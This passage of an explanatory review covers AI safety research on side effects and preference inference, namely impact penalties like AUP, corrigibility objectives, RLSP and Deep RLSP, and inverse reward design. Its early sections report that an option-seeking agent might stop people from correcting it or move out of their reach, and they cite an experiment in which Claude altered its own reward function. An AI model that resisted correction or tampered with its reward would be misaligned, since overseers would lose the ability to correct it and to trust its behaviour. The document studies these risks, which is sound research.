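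In Damage, AUP had no advantage on a typical random reward. Turner and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that the person's pacing changes the state at every step, so the agent can't stay in a single high-reward state until a collision removes the person. For an agent with random preferences, the collision would then close off some options and improve others. Whatever the cause, under a $\mathcal{D}$ that includes no information about people, hurting a person scores almost the same as walking around them.

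The hand-written reward does penalize the mistake, because the researchers included the person in it. The differences of 472 and 495 are so large because the deduction of 2 apparently applies at every step after the mistake, for a discounted total of up to $2/(1-0.996)=500$. Turner and colleagues call this result unsurprising, because they designed AUP to pass these levels.

The reversed reward is a better test of keeping options open because the agent gets it for jamming the crate or bumping into the person. AUP lost very little here, since an agent that has left the crate alone can still jam it after the correction and misses only the reward from the first ten steps, at most about 20. An agent that has already jammed the crate can't free it. In Damage, the reversed reward would have to be about 25 times as likely as the hand-written one for the plain agent to have the better expected score.

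These experiments evaluate AUP, not the game's solution. They did not include an agent trained on $R'$, so they don't show how an agent that actively seeks option value would behave.

### Corrections the agent could prevent

Such an agent might behave badly, because the second term of the theorem gives it an incentive to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares the world with people may stop them from correcting it, to keep pursuing its present objective. It may also wander out of their reach. Neither can happen in the game, where the message arrives with the same probability whatever the agent does. In the model, correction is certain to come eventually, but outside it an agent with more power may be harder to correct.

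AUP's penalty on gains in ability is a mistake if we consider only the game, because extra options can only help an agent that will later learn the true reward. The penalty makes sense only because the game leaves out how the agent can influence its own correction.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) handles correction separately from preserving options, so preserving options doesn't also have to make the agent correctable. The agent's objective has five parts, weighted so that the task can't override the others. In descending order of weight, they are deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, an AUP-style penalty and the task. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits in a one-round game where the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. This follows fairly directly from the first part, which gives a reward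 of 1 for waiting and $-1$ for acting or switching off.

### From an objective to a trained agent

The theorems describe the best policy for a given objective. Turner and colleagues add that we can know which objective an agent should have without knowing how to train an agent that has it. They also warn in a footnote that treating reward functions as goals can be misleading.

Turner makes that argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay published under the name TurnTrout. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and drop it in the bin. The robot may never come to care about the reward itself. Theorems about convergence to an optimal policy don't show that it will, because they require an agent to try every action, and a real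 robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The convergence proof for AUP has the same limitation. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize, which is more or less what the earlier work on impact penalties was doing. He has since added a warning to the top of an old post about AUP, calling the post's treatment of rewards as goals a misconception.

Others disagree. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's argument that many reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. In a later essay, Turner maintains that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, but withdraws one argument against expecting agents to seek reward. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward for training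 to strengthen. Language models, however, already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, though still not what ordinary training will produce by default. The essay cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

This dispute matters for large networks. A network trained on $R'$ might learn to preserve its ability to do other tasks, or it might only learn to walk around vases, and the two would look the same in a room where nothing else can break. The SafeLife scores don't distinguish them either, because the scores come from the training levels. The dispute doesn't affect the mathematics of the delayed specification game and hardly affects the gridworld tests, where the researchers could compute optimal values exactly.

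## Reading preferences from the state of the world

In the delayed specification game, the agent learns nothing about the true reward until somebody states it. A robot that enters a lived-in room usually has some evidence about the reward before then. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of a visitor who finds an elaborate house of cards in a room. The visitor will be careful around it, even if they have never been in such a situation, because somebody must have worked hard to build it and presumably wants it to stay up.

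The unbroken vase in Alice's room is similar evidence, except that she put effort into avoiding something. RLSP, the algorithm Shah and colleagues built on this idea, measures how strong such evidence is by accounting for every possible past.

### The inference step by step

Alice has acted for $T$ steps, starting in state $s_{-T}$ and ending in $s_0$, the state in which the robot finds the room. The robot observes only $s_0$. It knows the transition function and the list of features $f(s)$, and it has to infer the weights $\theta$ in Alice's reward, $r(s)=\theta\cdot f(s)$.

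To do that, it needs a model of how Alice would behave with any given weights. Shah and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational:

$$\pi_t(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{Q_t(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_t(s,a';\theta)}}.$$

$Q_t(s,a;\theta)$ is roughly the total reward she can expect after action $a$ if she keeps choosing in the same noisy way. An action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth 5 more is about 148 times as likely.

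The probability of any particular history is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and their results. Many histories can end in the same state, so the likelihood of that state is a sum:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\substack{\text{histories}\\ \text{ending in } s_0}}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

For example, suppose Alice has crossed the room once and had three routes to choose from. Two go around the vase, one over the carpet and one over the bare floor, and the effort of taking either lowers her reward by 1. The robot considers two candidate rewards. In the first, Alice is careless and only effort matters to her. In the second, she is careful, and a broken vase also lowers her reward by 4.

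| Route | Value if careless | Probability | Value if careful | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 0 | 0.58 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Around it, over the carpet | −1 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Around it, over the bare floor | −1 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.49 |
| **Vase whole afterwards** | | **0.42** | | **0.98** |

The robot finds the vase whole. It can't tell which way Alice walked around the vase, so it adds the probabilities of the two routes. If it began with even odds that she is careful, the posterior probability that she is careful is $0.98/(0.98+0.42)=0.70$.

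One crossing is weak evidence. If Alice crossed five times and chose afresh each time, the vase would survive with a probability of only about 0.01 if she were careless and about 0.9 if she were careful. Seeing it intact would then raise the posterior probability that she is careful to 0.98. The prior still matters, since a robot that started with a probability of only 0.1 that Alice is careful would reach 0.20 after one crossing and 0.88 after five.

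In RLSP the weights can take any value, so the algorithm can't simply compare two columns. It uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that makes $s_0$ more likely. The gradient is an average over possible pasts, each weighted by its probability given $s_0$ and the current weights. If actions have certain outcomes, each past contributes

$$\sum_{t=-T}^{0}f(s_t)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}f(\tilde s_t)\Big],$$

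where $s_t$ are the states in that past and $\tilde s_t$ are the states Alice would pass through from the same start if the current weights were correct. Suppose the current weights would often lead her to break the vase. Broken vases then appear in the second sum but not in the first, because no past that ends with a whole vase contains a broken one. The update therefore lowers the weight on broken vases. Dynamic programming computes all this without listing the histories one by one, but it still has to go through every state.

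The prior also keeps the weights finite. In the example, raising the penalty for a broken vase from 4 to 40 makes an intact vase slightly more likely, and so does every further increase, so the likelihood alone would push the penalty up without limit. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior that favors weights near zero.

RLSP returns only the most probable weights. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the full posterior, but they didn't pursue it because it was slower and noisier in early trials. That version could have shown which preferences were still uncertain, so that the robot could act cautiously or ask Alice.

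### Five small worlds

The inferred reward nearly always favors leaving things as they are, because the inference assumes that Alice was aiming for the state the robot finds. To get more interesting behavior, Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to an incomplete specified reward and scored the robot on the true reward.

The researchers compared RLSP with an agent that had only the specified reward and with agents that also had one of two penalties. The *deviation penalty* lowers the agent's reward for any difference between the current features and those of $s_0$. The other is relative reachability with the inaction baseline. They tuned the balance between the specified reward and the added term for every method. In the main comparison, they told RLSP where Alice had started.

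| World | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Batteries, easy | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| Batteries, hard | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Far-away vase | fail | pass | pass | fail |

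In the room with the vase, RLSP put a negative weight on broken vases. It also put a small positive weight on carpets, because Alice's likely routes usually crossed them.

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position is one of the features, and it changes at every step even if the robot does nothing. The agent with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, which kept it in the same place. Relative reachability protected the train because breaking it is irreversible. RLSP put no weight on any particular position, because the positions didn't help explain $s_0$.

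In the apple world, the specified reward is zero everywhere. There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice began and now holds two apples. RLSP put a positive weight on apples in the basket and a negative one on apples left on the trees, and the robot continued the harvest. A penalty can't lead to this behavior, because with no reward to earn, the best total a penalized agent can get is zero, which it gets by doing nothing. This test is slightly unfair, since impact penalties are meant to restrain an agent that already has a task. But the result shows that a state can be evidence of what to do as well as of what to avoid.

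The battery world has two versions. In the easy one, the specified reward covers both the running train and the purple door, and the penalized agents succeed if the penalty is small enough for the reward to outweigh the lost battery. In the hard one, the specified reward covers only the door, and an agent with a relative reachability penalty lets the train stop. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because even without one the agent has no reason to pick up the battery. RLSP has more evidence, because Alice started with two batteries, one is now gone, and the train is running. It infers both that she wants the train to run and that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would lead to nearly the same state. The second conclusion is unfounded, but the robot still delivers the battery.

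RLSP failed to protect the far-away vase, which is on the robot's path but nowhere near the shortest path from Alice's corner to her goal. Alice would leave this vase intact on any sensible walk from that corner, whatever she thinks of vases. In the worked example, both probability columns would therefore end in 1, and the posterior would equal the prior. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero as a result, and the robot walked through the vase. The penalties protected it because they don't depend on where Alice walked.

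### What the robot assumes about the past

A real robot would rarely know exactly where Alice started. Shah and colleagues therefore reran the tests with a uniform prior over her starting state, and the robot now avoided the far-away vase. If Alice might have started at the purple door, her shortest way to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase was evidence that she cared about it.

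Shah and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting to the few histories consistent with a known starting state. My less favorable reading is that the robot got the right answer by considering walks that Alice never took.

She actually started in the corner, so her walk was no evidence about vases. The same reasoning could make a robot protect a piece of junk that happened to be out of her way. However, someone who has lived in a room for years has crossed it from nearly everywhere, so the uniform prior is probably more accurate in a real home.

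In the other worlds, the uniform prior changed the weights but not whether the behavior succeeded. The weight on broken vases shrank because Alice had no chance to break one on many of the possible walks. The unfounded liking for carpets nearly disappeared. The weight on apples in the basket also fell, since one or two might have been there already.

The robot also has to assume a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has taken. If the assumed $T$ is too short, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could serve many different goals. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived 100 steps is better evidence of care than one that has survived 10. But it places little value on harvesting, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps would mean that Alice didn't want them much.

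In the battery world with $T=100$, the observed state is possible only if Alice waited until step 98 to put the battery in, and hardly any reward would explain such a delay. In the worst cases, the robot did about as well as with the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues conclude that a wrong $T$ does no harm, but warn that this may hold only in their gridworlds. People make long plans, and a robot that sees only the end of one might infer a bad reward.

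A related problem is that the method models Alice's plan as ending at $s_0$. In Shah's example, a robot that arrives the day before she moves house might infer that she likes having her living room full of boxes. He has said that there was no good reason to assume the plan ends there. The team took the assumption from an older method that learns from complete demonstrations, and noticed the problem only when the work was almost finished.

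### Simulating the past with neural networks

RLSP has to go through every state, which is feasible only in small environments. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum over all possible pasts with a sample of likely ones. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, starts from the observed state and works backwards. One neural network, the *inverse policy*, predicts which action led to the current state. Another, the *inverse dynamics model*, predicts the state in which the person took that action. Alternating between the two produces a possible history.

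Each update of the reward has three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from $s_0$ and add up the features along the way.
2. From the state where that history begins, simulate forwards with the policy that suits the current reward, and add up the features again.
3. Raise the weights on features that were more common in the backward run, and lower the weights on those that were more common in the forward run.

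Suppose the current reward favors breaking the vase. The backward run starts from a whole vase, so the vase is whole throughout, while in the forward run the agent breaks it. The update therefore lowers the reward for broken vases. The weights stop changing when the two runs have the same features on average.

Deep RLSP also learns its own features, using a variational autoencoder related to the network that produced the auxiliary reward in SafeLife. Lindner and colleagues trained it on random behavior in the environment, and it encoded each state as 30 numbers, more than the state itself contained. They kept the reward linear in these features because a network that learned the whole reward from one state could assign 1 to that state and 0 to all others, which would explain the observation perfectly but teach the robot nothing useful.

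The researchers tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used in reinforcement learning. The tasks were to balance a pendulum, make a simplified cheetah run forwards or backwards, and make a one-legged hopper move forwards. For each task, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behavior, and gave only those states to Deep RLSP. These states include the speed of each joint as well as its position, so they reveal more than a photograph would.

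For comparison, the researchers tried *AverageFeatures*, which skips the simulated past and rewards the agent for having features similar to the observed ones. They also ran GAIL, a standard imitation method, and gave it the actions as well as the states. The table shows the average true reward over three runs.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | AverageFeatures, 10 states | GAIL, 10 transitions |
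|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the episode | 3,274 | 68 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

These results give little support to simulating the past, though it's impressive that an agent can learn to run from a single state. AverageFeatures did better than Deep RLSP on running backwards and on both versions of the hopper. A cheetah's joint speeds already show which way it is running, so the history adds little. The pendulum scores look like one success and two failures, because their standard error is about as large as their average.

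The simulated past was more useful for skills that are harder to infer from one state. Lindner and colleagues took two skills from an algorithm that discovers behaviors without a reward, and watched videos to judge how well each method copied them. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. It needed 50 states to copy a leaping gait well. AverageFeatures produced nothing like either skill.

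Deep RLSP also matched the original algorithm in all five gridworlds, but AverageFeatures did not. For example, AverageFeatures inferred that the robot should save the remaining battery because a battery was present in the observed state. Its failure to protect the nearby vase is less informative, because the feature counted broken vases, so its value was zero and the method ignored it. Lindner and colleagues expect that counting whole vases would have fixed this.

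These experiments never tested whether a robot with learned features would avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The algorithm learned its own features in MuJoCo, but those tasks were about imitation and involved nothing breakable. The gridworlds did contain breakable objects, but the researchers supplied the features by hand, because nothing about an ordinary floor square would lead an autoencoder to pick it out as the location of a door. In MuJoCo, the agent that produced the states also had the same body as the agent that learned from them, so the learner could copy the behavior directly. A robot in Alice's house would have to work out what her behavior implies for a different body with a different job.

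The backward simulation covered at most ten steps. Lindner and colleagues tried up to 30, but errors in the inverse dynamics model built up and the results got worse. They also needed a working simulator, because policies they trained with a learned forward model failed in the actual environment.

In the balancing and leaping tests, Deep RLSP learned fairly good policies while inferring the reward, but further training on the final inferred reward made them worse. After this training, the cheetah leapt erratically, fell over or did forward flips.

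### Work since 2021

In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how people guess someone's goal from a single snapshot. Earlier researchers had simulated complete journeys and discarded those that missed the observed state, which took more than 300,000 journeys per goal in a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues got comparable results with 10. Their algorithm traces paths backwards from the observed state, so every sampled path passes through it. They borrowed the idea from computer graphics, where a program traces light backwards from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach it. The algorithm's guesses also agreed well with those of human subjects.

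Their model also avoids the mistake about the moving boxes, because it assumes the snapshot could come from any point on the path. If someone is standing next to a green key, the algorithm can infer that they want the key in order to reach a blue gem behind a locked door. But it chooses among a few possible goals and doesn't learn weights for everything in the room, so it would need to be extended before it could protect a vase.

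No direct successor to Deep RLSP seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is about tidying. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to make six arrangements each of household objects in pictures of places such as pantries, fridges and shelves. The robot's task is to put away new objects as a particular person would, given that person's earlier arrangements and the objects already in place. Their system, which uses a language model to summarize where each kind of object may go, came closest to reproducing people's own arrangements. Methods that used both sources of evidence did better than methods that used only one.

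The system doesn't simulate how the shelves came to look as they do, and it doesn't need to, because somebody chose to put everything there. In a real room, the robot would first have to separate what people arranged from what merely happened. Even so, the data shows how little a robot can learn from one snapshot. The same person often put the same object in different places. On identical shelves, people cared more about keeping the mugs together than about which shelf they were on. A robot that saw only one arrangement could easily conclude that the person preferred the left-hand shelf.

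### Errors in the robot's model of the world

The strength of the inference depends on what the robot already knows. Shah gives the example of a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It finds a dusty vase and infers that Alice went to the trouble of making it dusty. A robot with no model of the world could still look for patterns and preserve them. It might keep vases whole because most vases are whole, but it might also stop people from putting warning signs on cliffs because most cliffs don't have one.

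Shah isn't very worried about this requirement, because how the world works is a matter of fact, not values. A capable AI system will probably have learned it for other reasons. That seems right for dust and vases, though the robot also has to know what Alice could have done and how much time and effort it would have taken. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that underestimates how busy he is will conclude that he likes the mess.

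Shah was less sure about features, which keep the algorithm from considering absurd rewards, such as one that favors only the exact state observed. A capable system may divide the world into roughly the features people use, or those features may seem natural to us only because we use them. The autoencoder in Deep RLSP was an early test of this, but learning features for a running cheetah doesn't show whether a network would pick out the things people care about in a house.

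The algorithm also assumes one person with fixed preferences. In most places, the state results from many people who want different things, interfere with each other and change their minds. Lindner and colleagues think handling such cases will probably require new algorithms.

### Preferences that nobody worked to satisfy

Even with a perfect model, RLSP couldn't infer that people want oxygen. The atmosphere contains oxygen for reasons unrelated to human effort, and people need it because they evolved in that atmosphere. RLSP infers preferences from features of the world that Alice's wishes help to explain, and oxygen isn't one of them. Shah adds that the algorithm might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since human activity has been producing it. He and his colleagues consider the problem minor for household robots but possibly important for more capable systems.

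The observation that the present state suits people is thus broader than the inference that RLSP draws from it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the broader version. It compares the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, $V^{\varnothing}$, with the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, $V^{\perp}$. An agent's performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

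$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}.$$

At $\eta=1$, the agent has wiped out everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. This includes benefits from both human work and evolution, so losing the oxygen counts. In the paper's example gridworld, $V^{\perp}$ is 0 and $V^{\varnothing}$ is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the agent's good starting state, and the rest from improvements people would go on making. The definition measures how much an agent could ruin but doesn't identify what it should protect.

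Impact penalties have an advantage here. A robot with a relative reachability penalty would avoid permanently using up the oxygen, because the penalty counts the loss of any state as damage, even if no one worked to bring that state about.

### Whether RLSP could replace an impact penalty

In an online discussion of RLSP, a reader asked why Shah compared the algorithm with impact penalties, which are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes. Shah replied that he hadn't meant RLSP as a replacement. He thinks people want an impact penalty to prevent catastrophes, let the agent do useful work, and require no information about human values. He doubts that any method can do all three. With relative reachability or AUP, a small penalty may allow a catastrophe and a large one may block useful work, and he worries that a medium one would do both. RLSP uses information about human values, which makes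 it better at permitting the changes people want, but it aims to prevent only some bad outcomes.

The reader then asked which part of such a system would prevent a catastrophe. Shah said that, if he had to answer, RLSP would form part of an AI that follows human norms and therefore does nothing too drastic. But he admitted he couldn't explain how the idea would lead to safe AI. He also warned against treating the inferred reward as a complete statement of what people want. Without a model of the mistakes people make, a robot that optimizes this reward can't do better than they did, and will mostly keep things as they are.

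Shah expected that having a robot record many people's behavior for months and infer their preferences from it would work considerably better than RLSP. The recordings would contain far more data, and small errors in the model of the world would probably do less damage. He thought RLSP might have one advantage, because a reward that mostly favors the present state may be harder to exploit.

Shah also explained that his team hadn't run RLSP on the gridworlds Krakovna and colleagues used for relative reachability because it would very likely fail there. Nobody has lived in those worlds, so their starting states contain no evidence about anyone's preferences. His team's own tests have the reverse problem, because the team designed the apple and hard battery worlds around something Alice wanted done, which no impact penalty could have revealed.

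## When the inferred reward and the specified reward conflict

The reward that RLSP infers nearly always favors leaving things as they are, but Alice usually gives the robot an instruction because she wants something to change. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) give the example of Alice asking the robot to clean a messy room. The specified reward favors a clean floor, but the inferred reward doesn't, because she has evidently been living with the mess. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a status quo bias and concludes that a robot will usually need other information about preferences before it changes anything.

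### Adding the rewards

In their main tests, Shah and colleagues simply added the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the specified reward counts. Suppose there are two features, the number of pieces of laundry picked up and the number of broken vases. The specified reward is 1 for each piece of laundry and 0 for broken vases. From the state of the room, the robot has inferred a weight of $-0.5$ for each piece picked up, since Alice left the laundry on the floor, and $-4$ for a broken vase. In the time available, the robot can pick up four pieces if it walks around the vase, or five if it walks through the vase and breaks it.

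| Plan | $\lambda=0.3$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room alone | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up four pieces, vase whole | −0.8 | **2** | 22 |
| Pick up five pieces, vase broken | −5 | −1.5 | **23.5** |

The robot does nothing if $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and breaks the vase if $\lambda$ is above 4.5. In between, it does what Alice wants. This range is 4 wide, the same as the size of the inferred weight on the vase. If the room had given only weak evidence about vases and the robot had inferred a weight of $-0.2$, the range would run from 0.5 to 0.7. So the designer has to choose $\lambda$ most precisely when the robot has the least evidence about what Alice wants to keep. Shah and colleagues could tune $\lambda$ because they knew the true reward in their test worlds, but a designer who needs to infer the reward can't tune it that way.

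### Starting from the specified reward

In a second combination, Shah and colleagues centered RLSP's Gaussian prior on $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ instead of zero and used the reward RLSP returned as the final reward. The prior's standard deviation $\sigma$ then sets how far the evidence from the room can move the final reward away from the specified one.

This is Bayesian inference with the instruction as the starting point and the room as new evidence. The prior expresses a belief about the reward that explains Alice's past behavior, and there is little reason to expect that reward to resemble her instruction. She has already arranged the room as she likes it, and she is probably giving the instruction to get something different. A sensible prior should account for this predictable difference between the two rewards. But if the prior put little probability near $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, the final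 reward wouldn't make the robot follow the instruction at all. Choosing the prior therefore still involves a conflict between describing the reward behind Alice's past behavior and getting the robot to follow her instruction.

Writing the two methods in the same form shows how close they are. With $\lambda=1$, the final reward is the $\theta$ that maximizes one of these expressions:

$$\text{adding: }\;\ln p(s_0\mid\theta-\theta_{\text{spec}})-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{spec}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \text{centered prior: }\;\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)-\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{spec}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

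The second term is the same in both methods, but the first differs in which reward the robot uses to explain the state of the room. With the centered prior, it uses the whole final reward, including the wish for a clean floor, so the laundry on the floor counts as evidence that Alice doesn't want it picked up. When the robot adds the rewards instead, it explains the room using only what is left of the final reward after subtracting the specified reward.

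Shah and colleagues compared the methods in the vase room, the toy train world and the battery world. They left out the apple world because its specified reward is zero, which makes the methods identical. They fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and varied $\sigma$ for both methods, since a larger $\sigma$ lets the inferred weights grow, which has much the same effect as a smaller $\lambda$. They measured the true reward the robot earned as a fraction of the best possible. Exact planning often led to identical behavior, so they also ran the tests with two levels of randomness in the robot's choices.

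The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding was slightly less sensitive to the setting. Adding also still works when the specified reward uses different features from the inferred one. But these worlds aren't a hard test of the conflict, because the specified reward never required the robot to undo something Alice had arranged, as it would in the messy room.

### Separating Alice's task from what she wants kept

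The conflict comes partly from Alice's own tasks. If she was walking to the black door when the robot arrived, RLSP may infer that being at the black door is good, which doesn't help a robot she has sent to the purple door. In the apple world, the robot harvested apples because Alice had. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one she set.

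They propose splitting the inferred reward into a task part, such as "go to the black door", and a frame part, such as "don't break vases". (The name comes from the frame problem.) The robot would then ignore Alice's task and optimize

$$\theta_{\text{frame}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

An algorithm could try to find the frame by looking for what stays the same across several people with different tasks, or across one person's tasks over time. Shah and Krasheninnikov also mention learning the frame separately as a set of constraints. The team tested none of these ideas.

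The split would help with the two doors, but probably not with the laundry. If everyone in the house drops clothes on the floor, an algorithm that looks for what people have in common will include clothes on the floor in the frame. The instruction then conflicts with the frame, and the designer must again choose $\lambda$.

Shah and Krasheninnikov call adding the rewards a simple heuristic and say that, ideally, the robot would notice the conflict and ask Alice what to do. The slower version of RLSP, which samples from the whole posterior, could help by identifying features whose inferred weight is fairly certain but contradicts the instruction. In his dissertation, Shah similarly treats what the robot learns from the room as a prior that further interaction with the person can update.

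### When one source is wrong

A conflict can also arise because one of the sources is mistaken. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words will infer with high confidence that she wants toast, while one that learns from her choices will infer cake with high confidence, so at least one of them will be wrong. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation.

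The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. This is valid if both models of the evidence are correct and the two pieces are independent given the true reward. The table shows what can happen otherwise. It adds a third possibility, pasta, and gives all three the same prior probability.

| What Alice wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Posterior |
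|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 58% |

The robot concludes that Alice probably wants pasta, although neither source suggested it. Every explanation fits the evidence badly, but dividing by their small total likelihood gives the least bad one a high probability. A better model of Alice would fix this, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't expect anyone to have a perfect one.

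They would rather have the robot fall back on a wider distribution over rewards. How good such a distribution is depends on how the robot will use it. They consider a robot that acts while still uncertain, keeps learning, and stays able to optimize whichever reward turns out to be true, as in the delayed specification game. They set four requirements for the distribution, all for the case of two input rewards that are weighted sums of features.

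A distribution that combines the inferred and specified rewards should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one or the other. If each source gets a few weights wrong independently, one of them probably has the right value for each weight on which they disagree, so the true reward may combine weights from both.

The distribution should also include intermediate trade-offs. Suppose an assistant can book Alice a flight that costs \$1 and takes 9 hours, or one for \$2 and 5 hours, \$6 and 2 hours, or \$9 and 1 hour. She has asked for the shortest flight, so the assistant specifies a reward that values an hour of her time at \$9. Her past bookings suggest that she values an hour at only about \$0.11. The \$9 flight is best under the specified reward, and the \$1 flight is best under the inferred one. But the \$2 flight is best if an hour is worth \$1, and the \$6 flight is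 best if it is worth \$2. An assistant that considers only the two extremes would never ask her about these intermediate flights.

The third requirement keeps the robot from becoming too uncertain to act. When both inputs lead to the same behavior, the rewards in the distribution should too. If both would have the robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask about soap. The strong version applies to any feature on which the inputs lead to the same behavior, even if they differ on others. The medium version applies only if they lead to the same behavior on all features, and the weak version only if every mixture of their weights also leads to that behavior.

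Finally, the behaviors that the two inputs favor should be about equally common in the distribution. Otherwise, a robot that protects its ability to pursue many rewards will neglect the rarer behavior.

### Inverse reward design

To meet these requirements, Krasheninnikov and colleagues build on an earlier method that treats the specified reward itself as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, observe that a designer usually tries out a reward in certain training environments and keeps it if the robot behaves well there. The specified reward $\tilde\theta$ is therefore evidence about good behavior in those environments only. They model its probability, given the true reward $\theta^*$, as

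$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^*\!\cdot F(\tilde\theta)\big),$$

where $F(\tilde\theta)$ is the expected total of each feature when a robot follows $\tilde\theta$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

In their example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass, but forgets that there might be lava. If the training map has no lava, the lava entry in $F(\tilde\theta)$ is zero for any reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava then drops out of the formula, so its posterior equals its prior. The robot therefore treats its instructions as uninformative about lava, rather than as evidence that lava is harmless.

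To make use of this uncertainty, the robot samples rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. If it maximized the average reward instead, it would behave as if the average were the true reward. In gridworld tests, the robot was much less likely to enter lava than one that followed the specified reward literally. This was true even when it observed each square only as 50 numbers, none of which indicated lava. Both robots did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The other robot did worse because its inference became harder. It had to find weights on the 50 numbers that explained behavior planned on the labels, and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

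Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, just as it avoids lava. Planning for the worst case also needs a baseline, much as impact penalties do. If the designer makes one option the baseline by giving it a value of zero under every sampled reward, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. When the starting state is the baseline, a very uncertain robot stays where it is.

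Inverse reward design seems to complement RLSP. If the designer tested the robot in rooms without vases, inverse reward design leaves the weight on vases uncertain, and the unbroken vase in Alice's room is evidence about that weight. Shah has suggested using the distribution from inverse reward design as RLSP's prior, which might make worst-case planning unnecessary. He added that this is hard to test in the lava worlds because no person has shaped them.

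*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends inverse reward design to several specified rewards, each written for a different environment. It assumes that the designer writes these rewards independently given the true reward, so their likelihoods can be multiplied. This assumption is reasonable for one designer working on one environment at a time, but it doesn't protect against errors in the model of the designer.

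### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), the method Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, combines the behavior that two rewards lead to instead of combining their weights. To draw one reward from its distribution, it does the following:

1. Choose a random number $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of histories. In each one, the agent follows the first reward with probability $b$ and the second otherwise.
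3. Treat all the histories as demonstrations by one person, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains them.

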